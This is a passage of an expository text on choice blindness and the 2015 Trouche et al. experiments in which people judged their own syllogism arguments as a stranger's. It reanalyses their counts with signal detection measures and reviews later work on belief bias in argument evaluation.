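Researchers call a participant who noticed the replacement a detector, and they identify detectors in two main ways. Concurrent detection means objecting during the task, for example by saying "I chose the other one." Retrospective detection means reporting the replacement afterwards. In the 2005 study, the interview began with broad questions, such as what the participant thought of the experiment, and became more pointed until the experimenter explained the trick. If the interview had ended with the question of whether anything had seemed odd, it would have added only one detection.

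In the experiment by Taya and colleagues, the detection rate for the same 32 people varied widely with how it was measured. They objected immediately to 17% of the swaps, and 37.5% of the participants objected to at least one. The figure rose to 75% when the questionnaire asked about problems with the task. The experimenters then told participants that the computer had tricked one of two groups, and 81% said they must have been in that group. Everyone had been tricked, so there was no untricked group to show how many of the 81% would have said this without noticing anything.

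People who catch one swap become suspicious and catch more of the later ones, so more participants will detect a swap in an experiment with eight swaps than in one with three. Johansson and colleagues also calculated their detection rates without the swaps that followed a first detection, which lowered the rates further.

### Politeness, poor memory and weak preferences

In a commentary on the 2006 article by Johansson and colleagues, James Moore and Patrick Haggard suggested that participants might suspect a mismatch but not like to tell the experimenter. The Lund group replied that many of the nearly 500 people they had tested were "utterly surprised" when they learned of the trick. Of the participants in the 2005 study who had noticed nothing, 84% said they would certainly have spotted such a swap, which would be an odd claim if they had noticed it and were hiding that. In *Self-Relevance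 Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* (2014), Sauerland, Sagana and colleagues found no reliable link in adolescents between detecting a swap and scoring low on a questionnaire about the need for approval.

Politeness may still keep more people from objecting to a swapped photograph than to a changed answer on a form. Someone who notices a changed answer can say "I must have ticked the wrong box", but someone holding the wrong photograph has to accuse the experimenter or doubt their own eyes.

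In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014) tested whether people miss changes to their answers because they forget what they chose. They asked 88 people to rate how sympathetic 20 faces looked, from 1 to 10, and then showed them three of their ratings moved by three points. Participants noticed 40.5% of the changes. The experimenters then told them that some ratings were false and asked for the originals. Participants gave the exact original about 46% of the time, whether or not the experimenters had altered it, and gave the altered number in under 3% of cases. They did about as well on changes they had missed as on those they had noticed, though their errors tended towards the altered ratings.

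Many people who miss a change can therefore still give their original answer when prompted. They may have judged the face afresh instead of remembering it, but either way their opinion had survived, and they had failed to compare it with the answer in front of them. People may decide whether an outcome is theirs partly by how they reached it. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) produced the reverse of choice blindness, in which people confidently rejected the outcome they had wanted because they had reached it through an incorrect action.

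It remains possible that people accept a swap because they didn't care much about the choice. In a supermarket, the Lund group had shoppers taste two jams or smell two teas and say which they preferred, then secretly switched them. Shoppers noticed no more than a third of the switches overall, and fewer than half even when the choice was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam.

Sauerland and colleagues tested more directly whether people catch more swaps when their choices have consequences, with 87 pupils aged 11 to 16. Some believed that their headmaster would use their choices, for example between two classroom chairs, to decide what to buy. Others chose between the same objects without this consequence. The pupils who thought their choices mattered caught 11% of the swaps at once and 58% when asked later, compared with 10% and 55% for the other group. Each pupil saw only one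 swap, and only nine caught it at once, so the study could easily have missed a small effect. Results with 117 younger children were mixed. The older children in this group caught more swaps between toys when choosing the one they liked better than when judging a fact about them, but the pattern reversed with erasers.

Other studies do find that people notice more swaps when they care about the choice. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) reports that children who chose between familiar chocolate brands caught about 85% of swaps, and that people caught almost every change to their answers about their own misconduct, such as cheating in an exam.

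### Noticing without saying so

Grassi and colleagues make the most serious objection, that many participants counted as blind to the swaps had noticed them. They tested 64 people in two computer experiments, each with eight swaps among 30 pairs of pictures. A camera measured participants' pupils, which widen with surprise. Afterwards the experimenters revealed the trick and asked everyone to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet. In 2005, Johansson and colleagues had given a similar test only to people who already said they had noticed something.

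With colour photographs, participants objected to 56% of the swaps at once. They later identified 83% of the swaps they had let pass, and wrongly picked only about 3% of the pairs the computer hadn't swapped. Ten people never objected, and nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Eight of the ten had still given reasons for the wrong picture. Participants' pupils also widened at swaps they didn't report.

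With black-and-white faces, which are closer to the original study, people later identified only 29% of the swaps they had not reported, and wrongly picked 9% of the unswapped pairs. But they also identified only 53% of the swaps they had openly objected to, so the test misses many swaps that people noticed. If people were equally likely to remember the swaps they noticed silently and the ones they objected to, they noticed about 47% of the unreported swaps, since 0.47 × 53% + 0.53 × 9% is about 29%. This is a rough estimate, and objecting aloud probably helps memory, which would make the true share higher.

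In the Argentine online study, people felt less confident about altered answers even when they didn't ask to change them. Rieznik and colleagues call this unconscious detection, but the program had moved every altered answer close to the middle of the scale, where people may feel less sure anyway.

Grassi and colleagues accept that their results may not fully apply to card tricks, where people have different reasons for keeping quiet. Their participants also saw more swaps than participants in the 2005 study. Still, silence is weak evidence of blindness, so the published rates are best read as upper limits.

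### A way to turn one's own words into a stranger's

The method is useful for research on reasoning because it can lead people to judge an argument they gave minutes earlier as if it were someone else's. An experimenter can ask someone to solve a problem and write down a reason, then show them a record in which a different answer, the attributed answer, appears as theirs. The experimenter can then present the person's real answer and reason as another participant's. If the person accepts the record, they will judge their own argument as a stranger's case against the attributed answer.

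Because the words are the same both times, a harsher verdict the second time can't come from a difference in argument quality, as it could in the earlier studies. Trouche and colleagues based their 2015 experiments on this idea, and researchers have since used swaps to study people who compare AI answers.

The doubts about detection also apply to this use. A participant who silently recognizes the argument as their own would probably criticize it less, which would make selective laziness look smaller than it is. But one who assumes the false record is part of the experiment, as nine of Grassi's silent participants did, might criticize the argument because the task seems to call for it.

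## The 2015 experiments in which people judged their own arguments as someone else's

Trouche and colleagues published their two experiments online in October 2015 and in print the following year. The team included Hugo Mercier, who had developed the argumentative theory with Sperber, and Petter Johansson and Lars Hall, from the Lund group that had swapped faces and opinions in earlier experiments. They predicted that people would reject many of their own arguments if they thought a stranger had made them, and would reject bad arguments more often than good ones.

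### What one participant saw

For the first experiment, the team recruited 237 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. Each participant worked for about ten minutes and earned $0.70.

In the first part of the experiment, the writing phase, a hypothetical participant named Nina solves five syllogisms like the apple problem, each with an unstated premise. For each, she picks one of five answers and explains her choice in writing. On the fourth, the apple problem itself, she picks "none of the fruits are organic" and writes "apples are fruits, and none of the apples are organic." Her argument is invalid because the shop might also sell organic pears.

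The judging phase follows immediately. The instructions tell Nina that she will see the five problems again, each with a different participant's answer and explanation, and that she can change her own answer. Next to each problem she also sees a reminder of her earlier answer.

On four of the problems the reminder is true, but the researchers invented the other person's argument. They made these arguments as plausible as they could and showed the same ones to everybody. Nina reads an argument for the most common wrong answer if she got the problem right, and an argument for the right answer if she got it wrong.

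On the fourth problem the reminder is false, though it looks exactly like the others. It shows "some of the fruits are not organic" as Nina's earlier answer. Her real answer, "none of the fruits are organic", is presented as a stranger's, along with the reason she gave, in her own words. If Nina had solved the problem correctly, the researchers would have attributed the most common wrong answer to her and presented her correct answer and reason as the stranger's.

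| Problem | Nina's real answer | Answer shown as hers | Answer and reason shown as a stranger's |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four ordinary ones | Right | Her right answer | The most common wrong answer, with the researchers' reason |
| The four ordinary ones | Wrong | Her wrong answer | The right answer, with the researchers' reason |
| The fourth | Right | The most common wrong answer | Her right answer, with her own reason |
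| The fourth | Wrong | The right answer | Her wrong answer, with her own reason |

Nina can now keep the answer attributed to her, switch to the stranger's, or pick one of the other three. Trouche and colleagues count keeping the attributed answer as rejecting the argument, and switching as accepting it. So a participant who "rejected" an argument did not necessarily think it was bad, just as Sarah, in Mercier's example of the two apartments, could accept Martin's point and still prefer Soho. Lombrozo, writing for New Hampshire Public Radio, says only that participants did not find their own argument compelling enough to give up what they took to be their first answer.

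The researchers made the swap on one syllogism for 119 participants and on a different one for the other 118, so that the result would not depend on the quirks of a single problem. They label the two EA3 and EA4. In logicians' code, E stands for a premise with "no", A for a premise with "all", and the number for how the terms are arranged. In the traditional numbering, the apple problem is an EA3, since no apples are organic and all apples are fruits.

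### Who noticed the swap

At the end, the researchers asked participants what they thought of the experiment, then whether anything about it had seemed strange. Next, they described the swap and asked whether participants had noticed it. Anyone who said yes also had to say how often it had happened and on which problems.

In the first experiment, 53% said they had noticed that the argument was their own. The team had expected far fewer, based on earlier choice blindness studies, and had begun with 160 participants. They then recruited another 77 to get closer to their target number of people who hadn't noticed. Adding participants after seeing some of the data can make a chance finding more likely, but the second experiment gave almost the same figures.

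People probably catch a swap more easily when they have written a reason, since they may recognize their own wording. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) used the same kind of swap and the same closing questions with estimates of life expectancy in various countries, given without reasons. In its first experiment, only 23% said they had noticed the swap.

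Some of the 53% who said they had noticed the swap may not have. Only 32% of them could say which problem the researchers had altered, and the question had just explained the trick, which made it easy to answer yes. Trouche and colleagues still counted all of them as detectors, to be sure that the remaining participants had really taken their own argument for someone else's. They also asked about the swap directly, so anyone who had noticed it without saying so would have had to deny it.

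Excluding the participants who said they had noticed the swap left a group that was weaker at the task than the full sample. Of the participants who had answered the swapped problem correctly, 64% said they had noticed, compared with 41% of those who had answered it wrongly. Only 41% of the remaining group had solved the swapped problem, while in the full sample 60% solved the EA3 problem and 46% the EA4 problem. The well-known result that people reject more than half of their own arguments comes from this remaining group, which was less than half of the sample.

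### How they judged their own reasons

Three participants chose neither the attributed answer nor their own earlier one, and the team excluded them because their choices were hard to interpret. Of the remaining 108 non-detectors, 60 (56%) rejected the argument they had written a few minutes earlier.

The non-detectors rejected bad arguments more often than good ones. Of the 64 who had originally given a wrong answer, 42 (66%) rejected their own argument for it, compared with 18 (41%) of the 44 who had originally been right. The odds of rejection were about 2.8 times as high for arguments that supported a wrong answer. If the correctness of the answer made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 2% of the time. In the terms used earlier, the non-detectors were both strict and able to discriminate to some degree.

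Each non-detector judged only one argument of their own, so the comparison is between people who had solved the problem and people who had not. The two groups may differ in other ways.

The researchers also sorted the arguments by the answer they supported, without assessing the arguments themselves. That is safe for wrong answers, but someone can give a bad reason for the right answer, such as "some of the fruits are not organic, because shops usually stock both kinds." A careful reader should reject that argument, so some of the 18 rejections of arguments for right answers may have been fair. If so, the participants were better at telling good arguments from bad ones than the figures suggest.

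Trouche and colleagues also report that the share of right answers among non-detectors rose from 41% in the writing phase to 62% in the judging phase. The swap produced much of this rise, so it overstates the benefit of judging a stranger's argument. The researchers had attributed the right answer to everyone who had been wrong, so 59% of the 108 people would have ended up right if they had all ignored the argument and kept the attributed answer. The difference between the rejection rates for good and bad arguments is better evidence that people were judging the reasons.

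The ordinary problems also give some support. Both detectors and non-detectors gave more right answers after reading the other person's argument, and on most of these problems both groups rejected arguments for wrong answers more often than arguments for right ones. The reminders were true on these problems, so false reminders can't explain the improvement. But the researchers had written the arguments, so these results don't show how people judge their own.

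### Why the team added a round of quick answers

The first experiment did not measure how critical people are of their own reasons while writing them. A participant who solved a problem in the writing phase may have had a correct hunch at once and then added a reason that made no difference. A participant who got it wrong may have had a bad hunch that reasoning failed to correct, which many dual-process theorists expect to be common. To find out how writing a reason affects an answer, the team needed to know what answer people gave before writing the reason.

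In the second experiment, 174 new participants from the same website first gave a "fast, intuitive answer" to each of the five problems. In the writing phase, the researchers showed them the problems again with accurate reminders of their quick answers, asked for an argument for each answer, and let them change their answers. The judging phase was the same as before, except that the researchers made the swap on the same problem, an EA3, for everyone.

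The extra round also tested whether people did better in the judging phase only because they were seeing the problems for the second time. If practice helped, they should have improved in the writing phase, where they now saw the problems for the second time.

Participants might have denied noticing the swap because they were afraid of losing their payment, so half of them first read a note saying they would be paid whatever they answered. The note made no clear difference. Of those who read it, 48% said they had noticed the swap, compared with 44% of the others.

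### Writing a reason rarely changed the answer

Participants solved an average of 2.9 of the five problems with their quick answers, and 2.9 again after writing their reasons. On the problem that the researchers would later swap, 141 people kept their quick answer when they wrote their reasons and 23 changed it. Of those with a right answer, 13% changed it, compared with 17% of those with a wrong one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If people had examined their own reasons critically, they would have kept right answers and dropped wrong ones.

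Of the 86 people who didn't notice that the argument was their own, 19 changed their answer. People in this group were no more likely to give up a wrong answer (20%) than a right one (about 24%). The share with the right answer fell from 53% to 43%, because some people gave up right answers and very few switched to them.

In their discussion of the experiment, Trouche and colleagues say that participants rejected only 5% of the invalid answers in the writing phase, but their results section gives 17%. The 17% includes everyone who dropped a wrong answer, even if they switched to another wrong one. The 5% seems to include only people who switched from a wrong answer to the right one. The published percentages imply that about 3 of the roughly 60 participants with a wrong quick answer did this. Among non-detectors, it was about 2 of 40, which is also 5%.

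The team compares the 5% with the 13% of right answers that people gave up. The figures aren't quite comparable, because the 13% includes every change and the 5% leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another. The conclusion is the same either way, since participants who wrote down their reasons were no more likely to drop wrong answers than right ones.

The instructions may have contributed to this. The researchers showed people an answer and asked them to argue for it, which encourages them to defend the answer more than check it. Wason and Evans made a similar request in the 1970s, and their participants also found reasons for whatever answer they had. But people asked to defend an answer can still notice that their defence fails, and the participants were free to change their minds.

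### The same reasons, from a "stranger"

In the judging phase, 46% of participants said they had noticed the swap, but only 40% of these could name the right problem. As before, people who had answered correctly were more likely to notice (61% versus 30%). The team excluded eight participants who chose a third answer, leaving 86 non-detectors, whose decisions were similar to those in the first experiment.

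| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 237 | 174 |
| Said they had noticed the swap | 53% | 46% |
| Non-detectors who rejected their own argument | 60 of 108 (56%) | 50 of 86 (58%) |
| Rejected their argument for a wrong answer | 42 of 64 (66%) | 34 of 49 (69%) |
| Rejected their argument for a right answer | 18 of 44 (41%) | 16 of 37 (43%) |
| Right answers after writing, then after judging | 41%, then 62% | 43%, then 64% |

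People again rejected wrong answers more often than right ones, with odds of rejection about 2.9 times as high, a statistically significant difference. The second experiment adds a comparison between phases, in which the same 86 people dealt with the same problem twice. While writing their reasons, 22% of them changed their answer, and they gave up right and wrong answers about equally often. When they took those reasons for a stranger's, 58% rejected them, and they rejected bad reasons more often than good ones.

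The 22% and the 58% do not measure quite the same thing, however. Participants who did nothing in the writing phase kept their own answer and so accepted their own reason, while those who did nothing in the judging phase kept the answer attributed to them and so rejected their own reason. A preference for whatever answer people seem to have given would therefore produce few rejections in the writing phase and many in the judging phase. Trouche and colleagues found such a preference in their 2018 experiments, even when there were no arguments to judge. It would explain the high rate of rejection, but not why people rejected bad arguments more often than good ones.

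### How Trouche and colleagues interpret the results

Trouche and colleagues call the experiments "a very clear demonstration of the selective laziness of reasoning." In their view, people who produce arguments mostly justify an answer they already had, and don't examine the justification closely. When the same people take the same arguments for someone else's, they become critical and can tell good ones from bad. So they have the skill to find the flaws but aren't inclined to look for them while writing. This counts against the simplest version of Kahneman's account.

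"The Selective Laziness of Reasoning" also says that people are not "overly critical" of strangers' arguments. That is a generous reading of the figures for right answers. In both experiments, some participants whose original answer was right did not notice that the argument they were judging was their own. More than 40% of them kept a wrong answer they had never given, even though the same argument had satisfied them minutes before. In his 2016 review, Mercier argues that a decent argument should change people's minds on topics where they have only a weak opinion. Few participants probably had strong opinions about the fruit in an imaginary shop, so I would expect a good argument to succeed more often than it did. However, the arguments were short, and some were probably poor even though they supported the right answer.

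The team connects the results to the argumentative theory. The experiments fit its account of lazy speakers and careful listeners, but they don't test its claim that speakers improve a weak reason once someone objects, because no participant answered an objection. In *Reasoning and Argumentation*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Mercier (2025) distinguishes reasoning, a private weighing of reasons, from argumentation, in which at least two people take turns. In the judging phase, participants read one turn of an argument and then decided privately.

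It is less clear why people judge an argument differently when it seems to come from someone else. Trouche and colleagues write of "more stringent criteria", which suggests that people set a higher bar, while the word "laziness" suggests that they put less effort into their own arguments. A higher bar alone would make people reject more arguments, good and bad, whereas more effort should help them tell the two apart. In the judging phase, people rejected bad arguments more often than good ones, which suggests that effort explains at least part of the change.

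Mercier and Sperber (2019), in a reply to critics, also attribute the difference to effort. They predict that a speaker's standing affects how hard people work to understand the speaker's reasons, but that people who put in the same effort will reach the same verdict whoever is speaking. Their example is a mathematical proof, which convinces a competent audience just as well if a scoundrel presents it. In a test they report, people read equally strong arguments from highly trusted and highly distrusted sources, and the source did not seem to affect their evaluations. On this view, Nina rejects her own reason because she now reads it properly, not because she holds strangers to a different standard.

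Near the start of their article, Trouche and colleagues say that people generally examine an argument carefully when they disagree with its conclusion, whoever wrote it. People may therefore read a stranger's argument carelessly if they agree with its conclusion. Trouche and colleagues treat carelessness in producing arguments as one case of a wider leniency towards agreeable conclusions, so they see their results as analogous to belief bias.

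The experiments compared people's own arguments with arguments they disagreed with, to match an ordinary dispute, where each side tries to convince the other. On all five problems, the supposed stranger supported a different answer from the one recorded as the participant's. The experiments therefore did not directly test whether agreement makes people lenient towards other people's reasons.

Every participant had already answered the question before judging an argument about it, and the argument gave them a reason to abandon their answer. A rater who reads a model's answer to a question they have never tried to answer has no earlier answer for the argument to contradict.

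## What the experiments leave open and what later studies found, 2016 to 2024

The claim that people judge their own reasons more critically when they think the reasons are a stranger's rests on 194 decisions by participants who did not notice the swap. Trouche and colleagues published the counts behind their percentages, so readers can work out how strongly those decisions support the claim.

### What the counts support

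In the first experiment, non-detectors rejected their own arguments 56% of the time, close to the 50% expected if they had chosen between the two answers at random. If all 108 had chosen at random, there would have been about a one-in-seven chance of 60 or more rejections. In the second experiment, 86 people choosing at random would have had about a one-in-twelve chance of producing at least the 50 rejections observed. The same people had settled for these arguments minutes earlier, so something did change, but people who had lost interest in the problem and picked either answer at random would show the same change.

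The rise in right answers from 41% to 62% is also weak evidence, because the 64 people (59%) who had been wrong would all have ended up right by keeping the answer attributed to them. Of those 64, 22 switched back to their wrong answer, while 26 of the other 44 switched back to their right one, so 64 − 22 + 26 = 68 people ended up right. That is four more than if everyone had kept the attributed answer. In the second experiment, the same calculation gives 49 − 15 + 21 = 55, a gain of six.

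People who guess at random or always keep the attributed answer reject good and bad arguments equally often. Neither habit can explain why non-detectors rejected 66% of the arguments for wrong answers but only 41% of those for right ones. The finding rests on this gap, which can be measured with d′, the measure of discrimination introduced earlier. H, the share of arguments for right answers that people accepted, is 26/44 = 0.59, and F, the share of arguments for wrong answers that they accepted, is 22/64 = 0.34. Since z(H) = 0.23 and z(F) = −0.40, d′ = 0.23 − (−0.40) = 0.63, and the measure of strictness is c = −(0.23 − 0.40)/2 = 0.09.

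The table shows the same steps for the second experiment. The counts for its writing phase are calculated from the published percentages, and "accepted" in that phase means that the person kept the quick answer after writing a reason for it.

| What the non-detectors were doing | Accepted, right answer | Accepted, wrong answer | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, judging | 26 of 44 (59%) | 22 of 64 (34%) | 0.63 | 0.09 |
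| Experiment 2, judging | 21 of 37 (57%) | 15 of 49 (31%) | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Experiment 2, writing | 35 of 46 (76%) | 32 of 40 (80%) | −0.13 | −0.78 |

People showed no sign of telling their right answers from their wrong ones while writing, but showed a modest ability to do so while judging. A judge with a d′ of 0.65 and no bias towards accepting or rejecting would sort 63% of arguments correctly, compared with 50% by chance. The students in the 1983 belief-bias experiments had a d′ between 1.30 and 1.63 on arguments with unbelievable conclusions, though they were asked directly whether the conclusion followed.

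These numbers are rough because they rest on so few decisions. Pooling the two experiments gives a d′ of 0.65 in the judging phase, with a 95% range of about 0.3 to 1.0, so people very probably did discriminate in that phase. It is less certain that they discriminated better while judging than while writing. In the second experiment, d′ was 0.81 higher while judging, with a standard error of about 0.41 (treating the two phases as independent), which is right at the usual threshold for statistical significance. The change in strictness, from −0.78 to 0.17, is more than four standard errors.

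The evidence for the change in strictness is therefore much stronger, but a preference for whatever answer people seem to have given could also explain that change. Such a preference can involve more than reluctance to click on another answer. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments in which people who acquired false beliefs about their own earlier opinions changed those opinions lastingly. Some of the 2015 participants may likewise have come to believe the answer attributed to them before they read the argument against it.

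### The half who noticed

Of the 411 people recruited for the two experiments, 110 (27%) missed the swap and rejected their own argument. This figure is a useful check on the popular claim that most people reject their own arguments. It isn't a better estimate of how people judge their own reasons, because those who noticed the swap never judged their argument in the belief that it was someone else's.

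The blogger Neuroskeptic pointed out in *Discover* magazine in October 2015 that the people who spotted the trick tended to have done well on the problems. A sceptic could therefore say that some of the participants left in the analysis weren't paying much attention to the problems or to their own answers.

Inattention could account for much of the strictness, and it would make participants look worse at telling good arguments from bad ones than they were. Suppose that 41% of the non-detectors in the first experiment clicked through without reading and so kept the attributed answer. They would account for every rejection of an argument for a right answer. The other 59% would have accepted all the arguments for right answers and rejected 42% of those for wrong ones, since (0.66 − 0.41)/0.59 = 0.42. On this extreme assumption, the attentive participants were lenient and fairly good judges,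 the opposite of what the headline figure suggests.

The exclusions also changed the mix of arguments. In the first experiment, 36% of people with the right answer stayed in the analysis, compared with 59% of those with a wrong one. People who understood the problem were probably the most likely to recognize their own reasoning, and so to be excluded. If so, a larger share of the remaining people with the right answer would have got it by luck and given a poor reason for it, which would make people look harsher towards good arguments than they are.

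Trouche and colleagues could reply that detectors also told good arguments from bad ones on most of the ordinary problems. That is a reasonable defense of the claim that people can tell them apart, but a weaker defense of the size of the effect, because the researchers wrote those arguments.

A better control would give each participant's argument to a real stranger who had chosen a different answer. Strangers can't recognize the argument, so researchers wouldn't have to exclude any of them. If the strangers rejected the arguments about as often as the non-detectors did, the exclusions wouldn't matter much. Researchers could also leave several days between writing and judging, so that fewer people remember their own words.

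### Judging the argument or solving the problem again

In the judging phase, participants saw the problem again with two of the five answers marked. They could have worked out which of the two was right and ignored the argument beside it. Someone who picks the right one of two answers 63% of the time will get a d′ of about 0.65 without reading any arguments.

The second experiment rules out the simplest version of this objection, since people's scores didn't rise when they looked at the problems again. But on that second look they saw only their own answers. Seeing a rival answer is itself a hint, because it shows that somebody disagrees and gives the reader one alternative to check. A shopper who had settled on "none of the fruits are organic" might see "some of the fruits are not organic" and realize at once that it is the safer conclusion.

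Solving the problem again can't be the whole explanation, because people who had solved it once should find it easier the second time than people who had failed. Yet in the first experiment, 59% of those who had originally been right ended up with the right answer, compared with 66% of those who had originally been wrong. In the second, the figures were 57% and 69%. The people who had been wrong were shown the right answer as their own, and a pull towards whichever answer was presented as theirs would explain why they did better.

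The 2015 team could have tested what the arguments contributed by showing some participants the stranger's answer without the argument. If those participants had chosen equally well, the arguments would have added nothing. *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs* (Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, 2017) reports a similar comparison in groups. A correct but counterintuitive answer spread when people could discuss it, and spread little or not at all when they could only see one another's answers. This makes it more plausible that the arguments helped participants in 2015. But members of a group can ask questions and answer objections, whereas the 2015 participants only read a sentence or two before deciding.

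Another remedy is to ask people directly how well the reason supports the answer, instead of inferring it from whether they switch.

### Who wrote the argument, and who agrees with it

When Nina's reason about the apples was presented as a stranger's, it also became a reason against the answer recorded as hers. The experiments can't show which of these changes made her more careful. Testing this would take a condition that keeps her record accurate and presents her own words as those of a stranger who gave the same answer. She would have no other answer to switch to, so she would have to rate the reason instead. She should think of the organic pears if she examines strangers' reasons carefully whatever they conclude, but accept the reason again if only disagreement makes her careful.

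Trouche and colleagues could reply that this doesn't contradict their theory, since they give priority to agreement themselves. But applying the finding to a reader who neither wrote the argument nor disagrees with it requires knowing whether authorship or agreement matters. Nobody seems to have run the missing condition with people's own arguments, but several studies vary only authorship or only agreement.

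A group led by the psychologist Aiden Gregg tested whether people favour a theory when it is described as their own. Improbable Research's *Introducing the SPOT effect* (2016) quotes the design and results of the group's three experiments. SPOT stands for "Spontaneous Preference for their Own Theories". Participants read about a theory, then received pieces of evidence one at a time and gave ratings after each. The wording repeatedly described the theory as the participant's own in one version but not in the other. Participants hadn't come up with the theory, but they still favoured "their" theory by 0.23 to 0.34 standard deviations (d, which compares two averages and is different from d′), a small effect by the usual convention. Having written an argument could have a larger effect, because a writer has also spent time on it and put it in their own words.

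Agreement by itself seems to matter more. Marin, Lindeman and Svedholm-Häkkinen (2024), in *Susceptibility to poor arguments*, asked 1,325 Finns for their views on cannabis, euthanasia, genetically modified food, immigration and nuclear power. The participants then rated 50 fallacies on these topics, mixed with 20 strong arguments as fillers, from 1 (very poorly justified) to 5 (very well justified). The fallacies came in matching pairs, one for each side. In one pair, both arguments attacked people and made no claim about cannabis itself. The argument for legalization was that opponents invent horror stories, and the argument against it was that supporters have too rosy a view of drugs.

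Participants rated fallacies on their own side 2.63 on average and fallacies on the other side 1.98, a gap of more than one standard deviation, although the instructions had told them to be objective and consider only the quality of the justification. The gap isn't directly comparable with the ownership effect, because each person's score averages many ratings, which shrinks the standard deviation and makes a gap measured in standard deviations look bigger. Nobody in this study had written anything, so authorship can't explain the leniency. People rated even the fallacies on their own side below the middle of the scale on average, so they didn't find them good.

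People who reasoned well on other tests were better at spotting bad arguments mostly when those arguments supported their own side. A combined score for thinking style and scientific reasoning correlated at −0.39 with acceptance of fallacies on the participant's own side and at −0.11 with acceptance of those on the other side. The difference fits the idea of selective laziness, since disagreement leads almost anyone to reject an opposing fallacy, while rejecting one on their own side takes a habit of checking. Marin and colleagues caution that the second correlation may be weaker partly because ratings of opposing fallacies were already so low that good reasoners had little room to do better.

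This is in slight tension with Mercier's claim, in a 2016 review, that the best reasoners or the most knowledgeable people are sometimes the most biased when they reason alone. Mercier was writing about people producing reasons, while the Finns were rating reasons that others had produced, so both can be true. The contrast suggests that the ability to reason well protects people from bias more when they evaluate arguments than when they make them.

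### Writers who overrate their own case

Fisher and Keil (2014), in *The Illusion of Argument Justification*, come closest to comparing authors' and strangers' judgments of arguments on real controversies. Their 95 participants rated how well they could justify their position on 20 issues, including universal health care and the existence of God, spending about six seconds on each. They then wrote the best argument they could on four of them and rated themselves again. Their average rating fell from 4.40 to 3.72 on a seven-point scale.

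People notice some of the weakness in their reasons once they have to write them down. This is compatible with the second 2015 experiment, in which writing a reason hardly ever led people to the right answer, because people can lose confidence in a reason and still keep the view it was meant to justify. An experiment that records only the view would not detect that loss of confidence.

Even the writers' lowered ratings were higher than other people's. Fisher and Keil recruited 27 judges from the same website, trained them on the same scale and had them rate 36 of the arguments, with at least seven judges for each. The judges' ratings averaged 3.31, compared with 4.03 for the writers' own. Writers who cared more about the issues rated their own arguments higher, but the judges didn't find those arguments reliably better (the correlation between how much writers cared and the judges' ratings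 was 0.12).

Fisher and Keil didn't select judges for disagreeing with the writers, so some judges presumably shared the writer's view. The judges were still stricter than the writers, which suggests that authorship has an effect beyond agreement. The cause needn't be laziness, since writers know what they meant and may credit their argument with a step they didn't write down.

Two of the attempted remedies failed. Participants still rated themselves higher before writing than after, whether they listed pros and cons instead of defending a position or began by describing a time their intuition had misled them. A third remedy, writing an argument for the opposing side first, partly worked. Participants still overestimated how well they would do, but those who cared more no longer rated themselves reliably higher. The correlation between how much they cared and their first self-rating was 0.16,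 compared with 0.45 in the original study. Participants had to think of the opposing arguments themselves, so this method gives little help to someone who can't think of a good objection.

### Better judges, or only harsher ones

Trouche and colleagues say that disagreeing with a conclusion makes people reject more arguments for it and also makes them better judges of those arguments. Rejecting more arguments wouldn't by itself make them better judges. Researchers have long argued about whether disagreement improves people's judgment of syllogisms or only makes them reject more, and Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann, psychologists at University College London, have looked for the effect in arguments about politics.

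*People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025) describes three of their experiments. Americans said how true they found claims such as "abortions should be legal in the U.S." and rated arguments for them. The good arguments gave statistics or causes, and the bad ones were circular or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition. Participants rated the good arguments higher, but agreement with the claim affected ratings roughly three times as much as argument quality did. In the third experiment, some arguments contradicted themselves, and the left-wing and right-wing versions contained essentially the same sentences in a different order, with opposite conclusions. People on each side preferred the version whose conclusion matched their politics.

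These findings concern how strict people are. If disagreement also makes people better at telling good arguments from bad ones, the gap between their ratings of the two should widen when they disagree. In *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments* (Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues, 2025), 112 Americans each rated four good arguments and four self-contradictory ones on a six-point scale. The good ones scored 0.68 points higher on average. Each step up a seven-point scale of belief in the claim added 0.20 points to the rating, or 1.2 points from one end to the other. The team found no evidence that the gap between good and bad arguments changed with belief, and people who disagreed marked both kinds down by about the same amount.

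The ratio of the belief effect to the quality effect depends on the materials. It was nearly two to one here and about three to one in the earlier experiments, and researchers could lower it further by making the bad arguments worse.

In *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning*, Deans-Browne and Singmann (2023) analysed one set of ratings in two ways. When they treated the ratings as points on a continuous scale, they found no link between participants' belief in a claim and their ability to tell good arguments from bad ones. When they split the ratings into "good" and "bad" and applied signal detection theory, participants told the arguments apart better the more strongly they believed the claim, which is the reverse of what selective laziness predicts. They suspect that the results differ because the two methods make different assumptions about the shape of the relationship,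 a problem that also affected the older data on syllogisms. Until researchers agree on a measure, studies of political arguments give no clear support to the idea that disagreement improves people's judgment.

The 2025 experiment also tested one explanation for the leniency. An argument that fits a reader's beliefs may bring related facts to mind, and the reader may then credit the argument with support it doesn't contain. If so, the leniency would come more from generosity than from laziness, and readers should claim to remember supporting statements that weren't there. The team gave participants a surprise memory test, with ten statements for each argument, and found no consistent effect of this kind. Beliefs seemed to influence people's memory only when the test was hard.

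Some influence of belief on ratings is reasonable. Deans-Browne and colleagues note that under a Bayesian model of argument, which is based on the mathematics of updating beliefs, a person's prior belief should affect how strong an argument seems. A reader with good grounds to doubt a claim is right to check the evidence for it more carefully. Rating nearly the same sentences differently depending on the last line is harder to justify.

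### Whether listeners are fair when nobody can object

*Natural born arguers* attributes biased ratings of the death penalty argument to counterarguments, which could also explain results like these. Mercier's review predicts such counterarguments mainly when someone already has a strong opinion, receives an inconclusive argument against it and can't reply to the speaker. The argument then fails to persuade them, or even strengthens their original opinion.

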